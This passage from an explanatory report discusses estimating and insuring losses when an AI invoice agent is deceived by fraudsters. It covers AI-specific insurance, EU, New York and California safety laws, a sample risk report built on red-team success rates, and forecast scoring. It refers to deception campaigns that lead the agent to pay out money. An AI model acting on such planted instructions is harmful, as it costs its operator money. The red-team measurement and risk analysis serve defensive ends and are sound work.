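A cyber policy might help, but MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing the wording of theirs too, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026). One difficulty is whether an AI system acting on its own fits the policy's definition of an attacker. The company should therefore ask whether its policy covers a payment that its own agent made voluntarily after someone deceived the agent.

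Some insurers do sell cover written for AI:

| Insurer | Cover | Relevance to the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays if a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level | Uses a test result directly, but ordinary accuracy says little about resistance to fraud |
| Armilla AI | Errors, underperformance and regulatory violations, up to $25 million | Would have to include deliberate deception |
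| AIUC | AI risks, up to $50 million | The limit is far above the company's simulated losses |
| AXA XL | An addition to its cyber policy, for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models | Excludes users of other companies' AI services |

In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about how customers govern their AI, which is closer to feature rating than to pricing from an attack success rate. CSIS quotes a February 2026 finding by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

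CSIS and Trout and colleagues both think insurers lack the information to tell a safe deployment from a dangerous one, but they differ on the outlook. Trout and colleagues believe cover worth billions of dollars per company is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data and standards. CSIS emphasises that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and cites research finding that its security requirements stayed shallow and poorly enforced.

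### What the law requires

The main AI safety laws require developers to assess catastrophic risks, but none of the three sets of rules below requires a numerical probability. These rules apply to companies that develop the most powerful models, so the invoice company has no duty under them.

In the European Union, developers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires them to identify each systemic risk, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable under criteria they have set and justified. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the analysis includes estimating the probability and severity of each risk. The estimate can be qualitative, so a developer may call a risk unlikely without giving a probability.

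The code is more specific about timing. Developers must carry out a full assessment before releasing a model and review their framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, their safeguards have become materially less effective. They must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk tier, and may give that estimate as a range or a probability distribution.

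The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

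Murray and colleagues wanted limits that state both a probability and an amount of damage. New York's act sets an amount but doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material.

The definition also partly settles what counts as something an attacker could have done anyway. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same one.

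The act requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities and, when they release a model, to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk, but the act protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published a careful probability would have some protection if that estimate turned out to be wrong.

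California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same definition and requires the same frameworks and release reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while JD Supra gives California's usual deadline as 15 days. These incident reports could eventually provide some of the missing data on frequency, though only for the most serious incidents.

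### A format for reporting the estimate

No rule prescribes a format, so the company has to choose one that lets others check its work. Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the exact version of the system it describes, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, and keeping expected, stress and extreme losses separate. Srivastava states that none of this has yet been shown to improve decisions, but it would prevent several of the mistakes described so far.

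The table below is a completed report for the invoice agent, with invented entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The model version, instructions, tools, payment limit and approval rules on the test date |
| Exposure | 2 million documents read a year, with attacks counted as campaigns of up to 20 documents |
| Campaigns a year | 5 to 80, middle value 20. Source: clerks' records and an audit from the year before launch |
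| Chance that a campaign fools the agent | 20.5% to 41%, middle value 29%. Source: red team test of 50 goals, 20 attempts each |
| Share that gets past later controls | 10% to 40%, middle value 20%. Source: staff estimates; nobody has tested the controls together |
| Size of thefts | $20,000, or $520,000 for 1% to 20% of thefts (middle value 5%). Source: judgement, with few records of large thefts |
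| Expected annual loss | $123,000 |
| Exceedance curve | Chance of losing anything: 65%; more than $500,000: 12%; more than $1 million: 2.8%; more than $1.5 million: 0.9% |
| Stress scenarios, without probabilities | An attack that works on most models: $200,000 extra. An update that makes the agent easier to fool: $50,000 extra. One deception that redirects a series of payments: $1 million |
| Harms left out | Leaks of suppliers' data, the agent's own mistakes, late payments and losses to other companies |
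| Expiry | Three months after the test, or earlier if the model, its permissions or the controls change |

The input ranges are the most important part of the report because they show which numbers came from a test and which from somebody's judgement. The simulation gives the low and high values a 25% chance each, so they are not strict limits.

The stress scenarios have no probabilities because the company has no good basis for estimating them. Including guesses in the curve would hide them among the better-supported figures. An insurer that needs to set a price can attach its own probabilities and show how much they add to the price. The company can still check whether it could pay for each scenario.

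A change to the system should invalidate only part of the report. A new model version makes the 29% out of date, but the clerks' records still show how often fraudsters tried before launch. If the company changes banks, it has to re-estimate the share that gets past the controls, but the red team's result still applies. Either change may also alter the number of future campaigns.

### Checking the estimate against what happens

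The company should save its forecast before the year begins and then compare each step of the forecast with what it observes. Campaign counts again give the earliest warning that the forecast is wrong. If campaigns average 20 a year, the chance of seeing 35 or more in a year is only about 0.15%, whereas if losses average 1.16 a year, the chance of three or more is still 11%.

The same records can test the red team's result directly. If the company identifies 20 real campaigns and 6 of them fool the agent, the success rate is 30%, close to the forecast of 29%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. One year of records couldn't distinguish the low value from the high one, though 15 successes out of 20 would show that the red team had missed something important.

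The field most needs comparisons of this kind. Moulton, Murray, Clymer, Xu and their colleagues all estimate losses or risks from assumptions, and none of their papers compares red team success rates with later losses. The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues comes closest because it compared forecasts with rates of misbehaviour in real use, but it didn't cover attackers or financial losses.

Simulated losses can't show whether failures in a test predict real claims. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent through 68,058 office tasks in a test environment and used fixed rules to convert its failures into losses for 300 imaginary firms. An average of 1.33 firms went bankrupt with insurance available, compared with 4.33 without it. This result shows how insurance could affect firms if the conversion rules were right.

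An insurer with many customers can also score its forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of a 65% chance of loss scores 0.42 if there is no loss and 0.12 if there is one.

An insurer gets a better average score across many customers if it distinguishes high-risk customers from low-risk ones. Suppose half the customers have a 5% chance of a loss and half have a 35% chance. Forecasting 20% for everybody is right on average and scores 0.16, while forecasting each group correctly lowers the score to about 0.14.

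The Brier score works badly for rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who always says 0% gets an average score of 0.0100, and one who correctly says 1% gets 0.0099. A logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them much better. Its penalty is infinite for a forecaster who said 0% for an event that then occurred.

Estimates of extreme losses take a long time to check under any scoring rule. In the simulation, the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year is about $1.3 million. To show with 95% confidence that the true chance is no higher than 1%, the company would need 299 years without a loss above that amount, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. If one such loss occurred, the company would need about 473 years in total. A century of records would be a poor test, because a loss with a 1% chance each year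 has a 37% chance of never occurring in 100 years.

Pooling data helps only if the companies are similar and their losses are independent. In that case, 299 companies could provide as much evidence in one year as one company could in 299 years. If they all use the same model, a year without losses may only mean that nobody found an attack on it that year. The company will have replaced its agent many times before it collects decades of data, so it has to check the estimate's inputs instead.

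After each change to the model or a safeguard, the red team should rerun its old attacks on both versions and add new ones designed for the new version. The old attacks give a fair comparison between versions, but a developer may have fixed those weaknesses and left similar ones open. The company then updates the affected inputs, repeats the simulation and issues a new report with a new expiry date. It should keep the old forecast and score it for the period in which it applied. If the company added a safeguard because of a forecast, a year with few losses doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because it described the system without the safeguard.
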